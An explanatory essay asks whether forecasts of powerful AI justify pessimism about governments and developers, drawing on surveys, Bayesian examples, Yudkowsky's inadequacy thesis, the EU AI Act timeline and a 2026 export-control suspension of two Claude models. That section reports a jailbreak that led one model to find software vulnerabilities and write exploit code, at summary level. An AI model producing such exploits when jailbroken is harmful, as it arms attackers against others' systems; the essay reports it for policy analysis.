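# Do forecasts of powerful AI justify pessimism about governments and AI developers?

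## What would make a forecast of powerful AI evidence about institutions?

Powerful AI is artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual work at least as well as human experts, including much of the research that goes into building better AI. Many people who expect it within a few years also expect governments and AI companies to handle it badly. But a person can hold the belief about the technology without the belief about institutions, or the reverse. An engineer, for example, may expect powerful AI by 2030 and trust regulators to cope with it. The question is whether accepting the forecast gives anyone a reason to accept the pessimism.

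Expectations of powerful AI and pessimism about institutions do occur together, even among people who work in the institutions concerned. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners, 87 percent of them current or former US government staff. Sixty-three percent expected systems like artificial general intelligence ("AGI-like"), with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, by 2032. Asked where defenses against AI threats fall short, 59 percent named speed of response, 48 percent legal and regulatory frameworks, and 38 percent coordination between government and business.

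These percentages don't show whether one belief leads to the other, and the authors call their quantitative analysis primarily descriptive. If everyone answered both questions, the share who expect AGI-like systems by 2032 and also name speed of response as a shortfall could be anywhere from 22 to 59 percent. It would be about 37 percent if the two answers were unrelated.

A survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, another US think tank, provides weak evidence that pessimism about governance does not depend much on what people expect of the technology. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports that 46 percent of the 362 respondents, most of them in North America, expected a few actors to be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035, while 54 percent expected dozens. Yet more than 80 percent expected little coherence in how the world governs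 AI. Even if everyone who was more optimistic about governance belonged to the smaller group, most of that group would still have expected little coherence. The evidence is weak because the survey question was about who will have advanced AI, not how powerful it will be.

In polling by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65 percent of Americans said that government had done too little to regulate AI, and the share rose to 83 percent among those who expected AI's impact to be very negative. This connects dissatisfaction with regulation to an expectation of harm, which is different from an expectation that AI will be powerful. Someone who already thinks the government is failing also has a reason to expect harm, so people's views of government may be influencing their views of AI.

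### The required response and the delivered response

Governance competence is the ability of governments and developers to notice a danger, choose a suitable measure and carry it out in time. The definition includes developers because AI governance covers the practices of private companies as well as public rules, as Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) note in *Governing rapid technological change*. The most important companies are the frontier developers, which train the most capable models. A government's competence depends on state capacity, its practical ability to gather information, make decisions and enforce them.

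Salience and races also affect what institutions do. Salience is how visible and pressing a danger is to the public and to those with power to act. Even a capable ministry may do little about a danger that no minister considers pressing. In a race, developers or states give up safety for speed because they fear a rival will get ahead.

According to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, 31 percent of people in the United States trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 54 percent on average worldwide and 81 percent in Singapore. These countries face much the same technology, so a good part of the difference must come from the governments themselves or from how citizens regard them.

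The required response is whatever would keep the risk acceptably low, together with the date by which it would have to be in place. The delivered response is what governments and developers actually do. Failure means that the delivered response falls short of the required one, which can happen because institutions do less or because more is required of them.

A government might need two years to establish that a danger is real, three to pass a law and two to staff an agency that can enforce it. If powerful AI is ten years away, the agency will be working three years before it arrives. If powerful AI is three years away, the bill will still be in committee when it arrives. The officials, procedures and quality of work are the same in both cases and only the deadline differs, so anyone who concluded from the second case that the government was incompetent would have to conclude the same from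 the first.

Delay, like a short deadline, can make the task harder. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that the spread of AI hardware, continued progress in algorithms and the release of catastrophically dangerous models could make it much harder, or even impossible, for governments to restrain AI later. A government that waits may therefore face a harder task with the same skills it has today. The Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge wrote about in 1982, is an older version of this problem. As Ojanen and colleagues explain it, a technology's risks are hard to foresee until it is widely used, and by then it is hard to regulate.

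Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, partly to give governments enough time to work out policy. The plan makes sense only if governments could do something useful with the extra years.

### Too little time, or no ability to coordinate?

The same distinction appears in a 2022 exchange on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the early debate about AI risk took place. In *Against a General Factor of Doom*, Heninger (2022) suspected that an overall pessimism was determining people's answers to separate questions. Richard Korzekwa pointed out in a comment that some pessimistic beliefs are connected for good reason. Anyone who thinks that current research will lead to AGI with little warning has grounds to expect both short timelines and difficulty coordinating around the risk.

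Korzekwa argued that other beliefs do not follow from that picture. One is that warning shots (alarming or harmful events short of catastrophe) will produce no positive change in behavior. He distinguished this from doubt about whether the change would be enough. He also wrote that some pessimists go beyond thinking coordination is hard because people make AGI "suddenly and by accident" and think "the relevant people and institutions are incapable of such coordination".

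One way to tell whether a pessimist's concern is too little time or incapable institutions is to ask how much ten more years would help. The extra time should improve the outlook a good deal if time is the problem, but hardly at all if the institutions are incapable. A pessimist who believes they are incapable needs evidence about the institutions themselves, which a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive doesn't provide. That evidence could be their past record or an argument for civilizational inadequacy, the thesis that societies regularly leave important, solvable problems unsolved because of how incentives and information are arranged.

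Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, had opened the thread by insisting that short timelines and fast progress should raise anyone's estimate of the chance of doom, since they leave less time to prepare, react and correct mistakes. After Korzekwa's comment, he largely agreed that the further beliefs should correlate only mildly with views about timelines, and he wanted someone to test how strongly they correlate in practice. Another commenter, leogao, defended holding the whole set of beliefs. He said his answers correlated because they came from one underlying model, and he expected an inadequate response even if the transition took months or a few years. Since that is still a short transition, it is unclear whether his pessimism comes from the speed he expects or from a low opinion of the institutions.

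A general view such as "aligning things is difficult, including AI, institutions, and civilizations" could partly explain the clustering, as Korzekwa allowed. That view links pessimism about controlling AI to pessimism about governing it, but it implies nothing about when powerful AI will arrive.

### When an early arrival counts as evidence

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true. The chance of a wet street may be 20 percent on an average day and 99 percent given that it is raining. To judge whether an observation is evidence for a hypothesis, we compare two conditional probabilities, the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true and its probability if the hypothesis is false. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. The observation supports the hypothesis if the ratio is above 1 and counts against it if the ratio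 is below 1. An observation, however dramatic it is, is not evidence either way if the ratio is exactly 1.

Applied to institutions, the hypothesis is that governance is weak, and the observation is that powerful AI arrives by some date. The one direct link between them is that strong governance might slow AI down, which makes an early arrival somewhat more likely where governance is weak. The forecasting literature gives this modest support. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats deliberate regulation and slowdown as a plausible influence on timelines, but notes that competitive pressure discourages acting alone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists regulatory intervention among the conditions that could bring a long stagnation in AI. The other conditions it lists are a technical plateau, bottlenecks in computing power, tighter credit and public backlash,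 most of which have little to do with how competent a government is.

Suppose that powerful AI by a given date has a probability of 0.5 under weak governance and 0.3 under strong governance, and that someone starts out thinking weak and strong equally likely. Picture 200 possible worlds, 100 of each kind. Powerful AI arrives on time in 50 of the weakly governed worlds and in 30 of the strongly governed ones. Of the 80 worlds where it arrives, 50 have weak governance:

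50 / (50 + 30) = 0.625

The probability of weak governance has risen from a prior of 50 percent to 62.5 percent. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.3, or about 1.67, and multiplying even odds by it gives odds of 5 to 3. The inputs are illustrative, not estimates.

A forecast changes the probability of weak governance less than an arrival would, because the forecaster is not certain that powerful AI will arrive. On the same numbers, powerful AI initially had a 40 percent chance of arriving by the date. Someone who raises that to 80 percent should put weak governance at about 58 percent, assuming that whatever changed her mind bears on governance only through the arrival date. That assumption often fails. If she has learned that powerful AI is technically easy, it becomes likely under either kind of government, and the two probabilities of arrival move closer together. If they are 0.9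 and 0.85 instead of 0.5 and 0.3, even a certain arrival raises the probability of weak governance only from 50 percent to about 51.

A forecast of powerful AI is not evidence about institutions if governance makes no difference to the date, or if the forecast assumes no slowdown. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, now states that its timelines are conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. Someone who accepts those dates has learned about the technology but not about how governments will act. And if a forecaster shortened her timeline because she expected regulators to fail, she cannot cite the short timeline as further evidence that they will, since she would be counting the same opinion twice.

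The arrival of powerful AI can also be evidence of strong governance. Competent governments can bring it closer by building power plants, funding research and attracting engineers. If the probability of arrival by the forecast date were 0.3 under weak governance and 0.5 under strong governance, arrival by then would lower the probability of weak governance from 50 percent to 37.5 percent. A government able to slow AI may also choose not to. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote the US Department of War's AI strategy of January 2026: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Whether that choice is poor governance depends on how large the risks are, which can't be determined from the arrival date alone.

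To compare the effects of the deadline and the direct link, suppose that strong governance has a 90 percent chance of coping with powerful AI given ten years and a 40 percent chance given three, while weak governance has chances of 30 and 10 percent. If strong and weak governance are equally likely, the overall chance of coping is 60 percent with ten years and 25 percent with three. The update from the direct link raises the probability of weak governance to 62.5 percent, which lowers the chance with three years to about 21 percent. Nearly all of the lost confidence therefore comes from the deadline. Other inputs would divide the loss differently, but a person can become far more pessimistic about the outcome while barely changing her mind about the institutions.

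### Indirect links

The direct link concerns what we can learn about institutions as they are from an early arrival of powerful AI. Powerful AI might also change how institutions behave, or the conditions under which they have to act, in five main ways.

- Speed: rapid progress brings the deadline for the required response forward, which makes failure likelier even if competence stays the same, whereas a more gradual course would, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out, leave more time to react.
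- Secrecy: if developers keep their most capable systems to themselves, officials may learn of a danger late, and the delivered response would come later and fit the danger less well.
- Race pressure: the prize for being first may lead developers and states to cut safety, which would weaken the delivered response, although fear of a shared disaster could push rivals towards an agreement instead.
- Salience: more capable AI may make the danger harder to ignore and so strengthen the delivered response, and more than 70 percent of Brandt and Segal's respondents thought that a serious accident would lead to more coherent governance.
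- AI tools for government: the same systems could help officials to analyze, draft and enforce faster, which would raise competence, provided that governments adopt them soon enough and can rely on what they produce.

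## What does the civilizational inadequacy thesis claim?

The civilizational inadequacy thesis is about how societies handle important problems of any kind, whereas speed, secrecy, race pressure and the other indirect links all start from AI. Anyone who accepts the thesis therefore has a reason to doubt governments whatever AI turns out to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, set it out in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. The book's practical question is when an individual can expect to do better than the experts in charge.

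### Efficiency, exploitability and adequacy

Yudkowsky begins with the short-term pricing of shares, which he thinks is what modern civilization does best. A price is efficient relative to a person if that person can't predict its average movement. Thousands of skilled traders look for mispriced shares, and whoever finds one makes money by trading it, which also corrects the price.

House prices lack this correction. Yudkowsky imagines a town with 10,000 houses for sale, 20,000 buyers who believe that prices only go up, and 10,000 investors who expect a fall. If these were shares, the investors could borrow some, sell them, and buy them back later for less. Nobody can do that with a particular house, so the optimists bid against each other until half of them give up. Yudkowsky calls such a market inefficient but inexploitable, because well-informed people know the price is too high but can't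 profit from knowing it.

A system is adequate if it turns the resources people put in into the results they want. Part of society is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if people have already taken every obvious opportunity to save lives at that price. A system can be inadequate and still offer no easy gains to anyone inside it. Suppose researchers will take on any project that earns two citations per day of work, and funders will pay for anything that brings enough prestige per dollar. Nobody will fund or research a cheap treatment that would do great good but earn neither citations nor prestige. One altruistic researcher can't fix this because she won't find a funder, and one altruistic funder can't fix it because he won't find a qualified researcher.

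In Yudkowsky's rough statement of the thesis, we shouldn't be surprised to find a rich democracy's central bank making a mistake, even when trillions of dollars are at stake, eminent economists have explained the mistake in print, and the country's own government is pressing the bank to change. He adds that we shouldn't be surprised to find the bank competent either. The thesis is therefore weaker than a prediction of failure. A 40 percent chance of failure would be enough to make failure unsurprising, so a pessimist who puts the chance at 90 percent needs further argument.

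### Three ways for a society to get stuck

Yudkowsky sorts the causes of inadequacy into three groups. In one, the people who make a decision don't bear its consequences. For example, the governors of the Bank of Japan receive no bonus when the Japanese economy grows, and nobody else may set the money supply, so their mistakes can persist.

Another kind of failure occurs when someone has the information that a decision needs but cannot pass it on credibly. The standard example is the used-car market. A sound car is worth $10,000, but a buyer who can't tell it from a bad one offers only $8,000. Owners of sound cars then take them off the market, the cars left on sale get worse on average, and offers fall further. Yudkowsky thinks warnings have the same problem, because so many people demand urgent attention for their causes that an honest warning looks much like the others.

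He considers bad Nash equilibria the most important group. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing course alone. Buyers and sellers both use the classified-ads site Craigslist because the other group is there. Everyone might prefer a better site, but the first person to move would find it empty. Scientific journals hold their position in much the same way. Researchers send their best work to prestigious journals because universities favor candidates who publish in them, and universities do so because the best work appears there.

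Yudkowsky admits that the sorting is somewhat arbitrary and jokes about forcing cognitive biases into the information group. Categories this broad will fit almost any failure in hindsight. He recognizes this risk and warns that anyone who relaxes their self-skepticism even slightly can produce an inadequacy argument for just about anything. In a later chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*, he expects some readers to spot just one of his mechanisms and conclude too quickly that the problem is exploitable.

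### The case of infant nutrition

Yudkowsky's central example of all three mechanisms is the intravenous feeding of babies whose digestive systems don't work. The standard American fluid took its fat from soybean oil, and many of the babies who depended on it developed liver disease, which killed some of them. European hospitals had Omegaven, a fluid based on fish oil. Yudkowsky argued that soybean oil caused the disease by supplying too much omega-6 fat and crowding out the omega-3 fats that infants need.

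In the book, a visitor from a better-run world asks why there are no riots. The answer is that few people understand the chemistry, and those who do can't make their alarm stand out from everyone else's. A large trial could settle the matter, but most of the credit in science goes to whoever first reports an effect, so those who would have to run and fund the trial have little to gain. A researcher who does such work anyway will struggle to publish it in the journals that universities care about.

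The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander later reconstructed what happened in *Details Of The Infant Fish Oil Story*, relying mainly on a speech by Kathleen Gura, a pharmacist at Boston Children's Hospital. In 2002 Gura needed a fluid for a child with a soy allergy, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let her import Omegaven within 48 hours. She gave the leftovers to colleagues studying liver disease in mice, and the mice stayed healthy. The team then wrote almost 20 grant proposals and got the same answer each time: "Everyone knows it's not the lipids." In 2004 the hospital gave Omegaven to a baby dying of liver disease, and he recovered.

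Yudkowsky's account leaves out that confidence in Omegaven then got in the way of testing it. The FDA paid for a small randomized trial in 2006, in which Omegaven cut deaths by a factor of four. The trial was too small to persuade outsiders, but it persuaded the Boston doctors, who then refused to put more babies in a control group. A trial in Hong Kong broke down when parents worked out what was going on and demanded Omegaven for their own children, and the large study that might have convinced everyone else never took place.

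Meanwhile the FDA had no application to approve. Fresenius, the manufacturer, had a cheap product for a rare condition and faced an expensive approval process. Fresenius applied in 2012, after Gura's team campaigned against the company in the media, and the FDA approved the product in 2018. In a follow-up, *Contra Drum On The Fish Oil Story*, Alexander pointed out that NBC had covered the problem in 2013 and that libertarian blogs were using it as an example of FDA delay by 2014. So the facts were public for years before most hospitals could freely buy the fluid. Alexander thinks hundreds to thousands of babies died preventably in the 14 years after the first recovery.

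The case supports Yudkowsky's view that a system can fail badly without a villain, but some of his details don't hold up. The FDA approved Omegaven as a source of calories and fatty acids for children who already have the liver condition. According to the label text reproduced by UCSF, nobody has demonstrated that Omegaven prevents the condition, or that its ratio of omega-6 to omega-3 fats explains patients' outcomes. Gura's account is also fairly favorable to the agency. Alexander agrees that its staff were helpful, and blames a system in which every treatment is illegal until someone has paid to meet very demanding requirements.

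That is an odd precedent for pessimism about AI, because the approval system failed by holding back a useful product for too long. A regulator that made the same mistake with AI would delay safe models, whereas AI pessimists mostly fear that dangerous ones will be released.

### What happened in Japan

The Bank of Japan is the one case in which a government later tried something like Yudkowsky's preferred policy. He had argued, following economics bloggers such as Scott Sumner, that the bank was creating too little money and costing Japan trillions of dollars in lost growth. In January 2013 the bank and the government jointly announced a target of 2 percent inflation. In April the bank said it would reach the target by creating an unusually large amount of money to buy securities, mainly government debt (Andolfatto 2016, *The failure to inflate Japan*). Yudkowsky reported that the economy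 immediately grew by 2.3 percent after a period of decline, and took this as confirmation.

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, checked the official figures. Japan's real output had not been falling before 2013, except during the global recession. It grew by about 2 percent that year, and he saw no clear change in the trend afterwards. The Bank of Japan also didn't achieve substantial, lasting inflation until at least 2022. Barnett concluded that the dramatic recovery described in the book hadn't happened, but he didn't conclude that the bank had been right to create so little money.

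Other evidence is mixed. From late 2012 to mid-2015, output per working-age person grew by about 2.4 percent a year, faster than in the United States or Germany. Yet total output in 2015 was probably at least 1 percent lower than forecasters had expected before the new policy. Sumner himself believes the policy raised output for a time, but he thinks "trillions of dollars" is too high.

Incentives can explain how a mistake could survive, but they can't establish that there was one or how large it was. This is a problem for readers who defend the book by saying that Japan was only an illustration and that the real argument rests on incentives. Incentives also don't explain why the Bank of Japan changed its policy. By Yudkowsky's account, it did so because a newly elected prime minister had campaigned on monetary policy and a new governor had taken over. Neither development gave the bank's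 governors a financial stake in growth.

### How Yudkowsky applies the thesis to AI

In the opening pages of *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky writes that before 2015, plenty of effort went into making AI more capable and almost none into alignment, the work of giving AI systems goals that remain safe as they become more powerful. If academia is inadequate, he shouldn't have inferred from its lack of interest that there was nothing useful to do. Researchers might ignore an important problem simply because it would earn them few citations and little prestige.

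Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, depends on the thesis in a different way. Most of the reasons are technical. One is that engineers can't learn to control a dangerously capable system by trial and error, because the first serious failure would kill everyone. Another is that time is limited, because even if the leading developers held back, weaker ones would eventually catch up as hardware spread and algorithms improved. Yudkowsky turns to civilization itself only towards the end, where he writes that humanity's situation is "not what a surviving world looks like". He argues that a surviving world would have a plan, would have started earlier and moved many of its best scientists onto the problem, and would have people in charge who looked for flaws in their own proposals. His MIRI colleague Nate Soares has drawn similarly bleak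 lessons from the response to COVID-19.

If the technical entries are right, the danger requires a greater response, but only the remarks about civilization concern how society actually responds. Those remarks describe 2022, when few politicians had given the danger any thought. A society's neglect of a problem it has barely noticed is weak evidence of how it will act once it has noticed.

### Why a forecast doesn't support the thesis

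Whether the thesis is true depends on how institutions have dealt with medicine, money, science and other problems. Suppose someone concludes from such cases that institutions have a 30 percent chance of badly mishandling any large new problem. If she thinks powerful AI has a 10 percent chance of arriving within a decade, she should put the chance that it arrives and is badly mishandled at 3 percent. If a new forecast raises her estimate of arrival to 80 percent, the combined chance rises to 24 percent. She has good reason to be far more worried, but her 30 percent estimate of mishandling stays the same, apart from the small adjustment for governments' power to slow AI down.

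So the forecast implies worse consequences if the thesis is true, but it doesn't make the thesis more likely. The thesis may still help explain why the two beliefs occur together on LessWrong, since Yudkowsky argued for both there and many readers will have encountered both.

### How much the cases can carry

Yudkowsky chose his cases because they were failures, and he himself calls the Bank of Japan example "cherry-picked". He used to rely on a different medical example, infections from the tubes that hospitals insert into large veins. These infections killed 60,000 patients a year in the United States, although a five-item checklist could cut them by half or more. When he looked again in 2015, hospitals were adopting such precautions and infections had fallen by 43 percent nationwide, so he switched to infant nutrition. The FDA approved Omegaven, the treatment in that example, the year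 after his book came out. If he keeps replacing examples as institutions fix them, he will always have current failures to list, however many problems those institutions solve.

The book also overlooks at least one success. The US government had been publishing measures of hospital quality for years on a website called Hospital Compare, yet Yudkowsky says that hospitals don't publish statistics on their results because none of them would gain by going first. A government can sometimes break a bad equilibrium by getting everyone to change at once, although few patients seem to use the figures.

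A defender can reply that Yudkowsky never claimed that institutions fail everywhere. He treats the stock market as close to the best people can do, and he wants readers to divide civilization into areas of greater and lesser competence. But then the general thesis doesn't settle how governments will handle AI. Someone would have to find out whether AI governance is one of the more competent areas by looking at who makes the decisions and what they stand to gain or lose.

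Institutions also perform differently depending on the stakes and how much attention a problem gets. Infant liver disease of this kind is rare, and most people had never heard of it. Powerful AI would affect everyone, and governments have mobilized rapidly against dangers they took seriously. Yudkowsky can answer that Japan's monetary policy had enormous stakes and that Nobel laureates criticized it publicly. But the bank acted only after an election that was decided at least partly by the issue, which suggests that political attention was more effective than expert criticism. Attention still doesn't guarantee good policy. After his wife suffered a rare surgical complication, a heart surgeon ran an online campaign that won unusually quick support from the FDA, though many doctors thought his proposals would do more harm than good.

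Finally, institutions that regularly miss large gains might still be good at avoiding disaster. During the years when the Bank of Japan was supposedly making its great mistake, unemployment never rose above 5.6 percent, and the country remained rich. Central bankers tend to prefer a familiar, mediocre policy to a promising but risky one, and that kind of caution could be useful with a dangerous technology.

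Yudkowsky would reply that a government that is merely adequate by ordinary standards will fail with AI, because control has to work on the first critical attempt. But that is a claim about how difficult AI is to control. Someone who rejects it can accept everything he writes about Japan and infant nutrition and still expect governments to cope well enough.

### Hanson on governance mechanisms

Robin Hanson, an economist and a friend of Yudkowsky's, makes a separate claim in *A Governance Innovation Crisis* about how a culture keeps its habits and values suited to its circumstances. One way is blind evolution, in which many varied cultures compete and the badly adapted ones die out. Hanson thinks the modern world no longer has enough variety or selection pressure for this to work. The alternative is for a culture to steer itself deliberately towards a goal that keeps it adaptive. This requires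 competent governance, and he writes that we have no "proven competent mechanisms" for that.

A mechanism can be unproven without being incompetent, and Hanson sets a very high standard by asking for institutions that can guide a whole culture over the long term. A government might fail at that and still be able to inspect a few frontier developers or make them report accidents. Hanson also thinks people could solve the problem, since he calls for vastly more effort to find and test better forms of governance. He doesn't mention in this argument when powerful AI will arrive. The argument would matter for AI if controlling the technology required institutions better than any yet tried, and whether control requires them again depends on what response is needed.

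## Does rapid AI progress leave governments too little time?

Any government response to powerful AI takes time, because governments have to notice the danger, agree that it calls for action, and then choose, implement and enforce a measure. The table shows roughly how long each stage takes for a major law, alongside the record of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI.

| Stage | What has to happen | Rough length | EU AI Act |
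|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Officials learn of the danger | Months to years | European Commission white paper in February 2020 |
| Agree | People with power accept that they must act | One to two years | 14 months, to the proposal in April 2021 |
| Decide | Legislators settle the text and pass it | One to four years | 39 months, to entry into force in August 2024 |
| Implement | Agencies hire staff, experts write standards, companies prepare | One to four years | 24 months for enforcement powers over general-purpose models, 40 to 48 months for high-risk systems |
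| Enforce | Agencies investigate and penalize | Months to years per case | Possible for general-purpose models since August 2026 |

The lengths are order-of-magnitude estimates, not measured averages, and the stages can overlap. Enforcement can be slow even after a law takes effect. Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an investigation into WhatsApp under the EU's privacy law in December 2018 and fined the company in September 2021.

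### How long the EU AI Act took

More than five years passed between the proposal for the AI Act and the date when the Commission could enforce its rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Companies originally had to comply with the rules for high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring and in medical devices, by August 2026 or August 2027, depending on the system. The EU has postponed those dates to December 2027 and August 2028, largely because the technical standards companies need weren't ready.

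Rapid AI progress was probably not the main cause of that postponement. The experts writing the standards fell behind the legislators' timetable, and they might well have done so even if the technology had been advancing more slowly. The delay is therefore some evidence about the institutions themselves.

The 39 months of negotiation are harder to judge. The 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out 19 months later, and legislators added such rules before passing the Act. If they had finished in 18 months, the law would probably have contained little about the systems that now cause the most concern.

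### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The executive branch can act much faster than a legislature. On June 9, 2026, the AI company Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer systems. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Both models were offline by midnight, according to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

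The letter came from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the department most likely used an "is informed" letter, which makes a company seek a license immediately and avoids the public consultation that a new regulation requires. He calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

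The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company reported that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit.

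Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. Kessler told Congress that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", but when a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that another part of the department handled such assessments. Two House Democrats and two House Republicans had already asked for the technical evaluations and the criteria for lifting the order in a *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). The legal basis was also odd. According to a Harvard Law Review blog essay, the department cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, although the order covered foreign nationals from every country.

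On June 26 the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The company had also offered the government expanded access to future models before their release. Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*), but in his statement he did not name any standard the model had met.

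The episode shows that a government can act on AI within days. It is much weaker evidence that governments can choose a suitable measure that quickly, which competent governance also requires. If Anthropic's tests are right, the order took a model away from all its users because of a capability that anyone could get elsewhere.

The speed also depended on the underlying export law, which Congress had passed in 2018, so the government had completed the slow stages eight years before it needed them. The models also ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. If the company had published the models' weights (the numbers needed to run them), anyone with enough computing power could have run a copy, and the government could not have recalled those copies by letter.

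### How much changes while a law is in progress

Suppose that a legislature takes 24 months to pass a law and that some AI capability doubles every seven months. The capability will double about 3.4 times before the law passes, which makes it about 11 times as great:

2^(24/7) ≈ 11

If it doubles every four months, it will double six times and become 64 times as great:

2^(24/4) = 2^6 = 64

These rates roughly match the long-run and more recent trends in a measure kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. If models could do one-hour tasks when legislators introduced the bill, newer models could do 11-hour tasks at the slower rate, or 64-hour tasks at the faster one, when it passed. At the faster rate, the legislature would have to finish in under 14 months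 to keep growth to no more than elevenfold. Over the 39 months that the EU took, task length would grow about 48-fold at the slower rate and about 860-fold at the faster one, assuming that either rate could last that long.

The length of the tasks a model can complete doesn't measure how dangerous it is, though. A model that can do a 64-hour programming job may be no more dangerous than one that can do a one-hour job if the longer job is building a payroll system, but it may be far more dangerous if it can now break into a power grid. The success rate also matters. A model that works half the time may be good enough for an attacker who can try a hundred times, but not for a hospital.

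A model's danger also depends on who can use it and what safeguards limit misuse. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Anthropic released one to the public and restricted access to the other because their safeguards differed. A new capability may also help defenders if they can find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them.

Fast growth in capability doesn't by itself show that governments are losing control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a gap between what AI can do and what people can control, which can widen even while institutions improve. But the paper's definition requires measuring both on fixed, comparable scales. Nobody has a scale for comparing an extra hour in the length of tasks AI can complete with an extra inspector or law.

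### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Technology tends to change faster than the law, which is known as the pacing problem. Governments face other difficulties too, so working faster would not be enough, and an early law is not always better than a late one.

A law passed early may be worse than one passed later because of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's risks become clear only once it is hard to regulate. A faster legislature would act before businesses and users came to depend on the technology, but it would have less information.

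The EU's experience fits both descriptions. Its law arrived late given how fast the technology was moving, yet the first draft came too early to deal properly with general-purpose models. Rapid progress makes this worse by shortening the time when officials know enough to write good rules and can still apply them without much disruption. If people need two years of experience with a technology to understand its risks, and society comes to depend on it after ten, legislators have eight years to act. They would have only one year if progress made society dependent after three years and understanding the risks still took two.

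One response is to build the ability to regulate before deciding what to regulate. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, recommend reporting requirements, whistleblower protections, government testing of models before release, and legal definitions that officials can update more quickly than a statute. They argue that governments shouldn't wait until the uncertainty is resolved, because this capacity takes so long to build. The advice is reasonable whenever powerful AI arrives, since much of the capacity would also be useful for weaker systems. But governments have to pay for it before the danger is obvious, when the issue gets the least attention.

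### Early arrival and sudden arrival

An early arrival leaves governments little time before powerful AI exists, while a sudden one leaves them little time between the first clear signs of it and its arrival. Early and sudden arrival affect different stages of the response, and a short timeline does not imply both, although people often treat it as if it did.

Suppose a danger becomes obvious when a capability reaches a tenth of the level at which controls must be in place, and a law takes effect 24 months later. If the capability doubles every seven months, it takes about 23 months to grow tenfold, and the law is less than a month late. If it doubles every four months, it takes about 13 months, and the law is almost 11 months late. At the faster rate, governments would have about 13 months of warning whether powerful AI arrived in 2029 or 2045.

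If powerful AI arrives in three years through steady progress, officials should be able to see it coming fairly easily, because each new model will do more than the last. The hard part will be passing and implementing measures in time. If it arrives in 15 years, after a long plateau and a sudden jump, they will have had plenty of time to build agencies but almost none to write a law once the danger is clear, so they will depend on what they prepared earlier. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) recommends emergency plans for several kinds of extreme progress, including one that leads to a loss of control over AI.

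A sudden jump is more likely if AI systems can take over much of AI research, because each generation would then help build the next. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes, as a possibility, how this could compress several generations of progress into a short period while regulators, courts and legislatures continued at roughly their usual pace. Expecting powerful AI soon is not enough, without further argument, to justify expecting it to arrive suddenly.

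### The case that institutions can adapt

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think that AI will affect society slowly enough for institutions to adapt. They distinguish inventing a new capability from its diffusion, the process by which people put it to use. Companies have to turn a capability into products, workers have to learn to use them, and organizations have to change their procedures, often within existing regulations. Each step limits the speed of the next, so the economy changes more slowly than the models improve. Narayanan said in his presentation of *AI as Normal Technology* that he expects AI's transformative effects to take decades.

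If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, most regulators can learn little about their deadlines from a forecast of rapidly improving models. Labor ministries, for example, would have years to watch employers adopt AI and to adjust government policy. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that lawmakers who act now against the risks of far more advanced AI would aim at the wrong targets, as a review on the legal site Jotwell explains.

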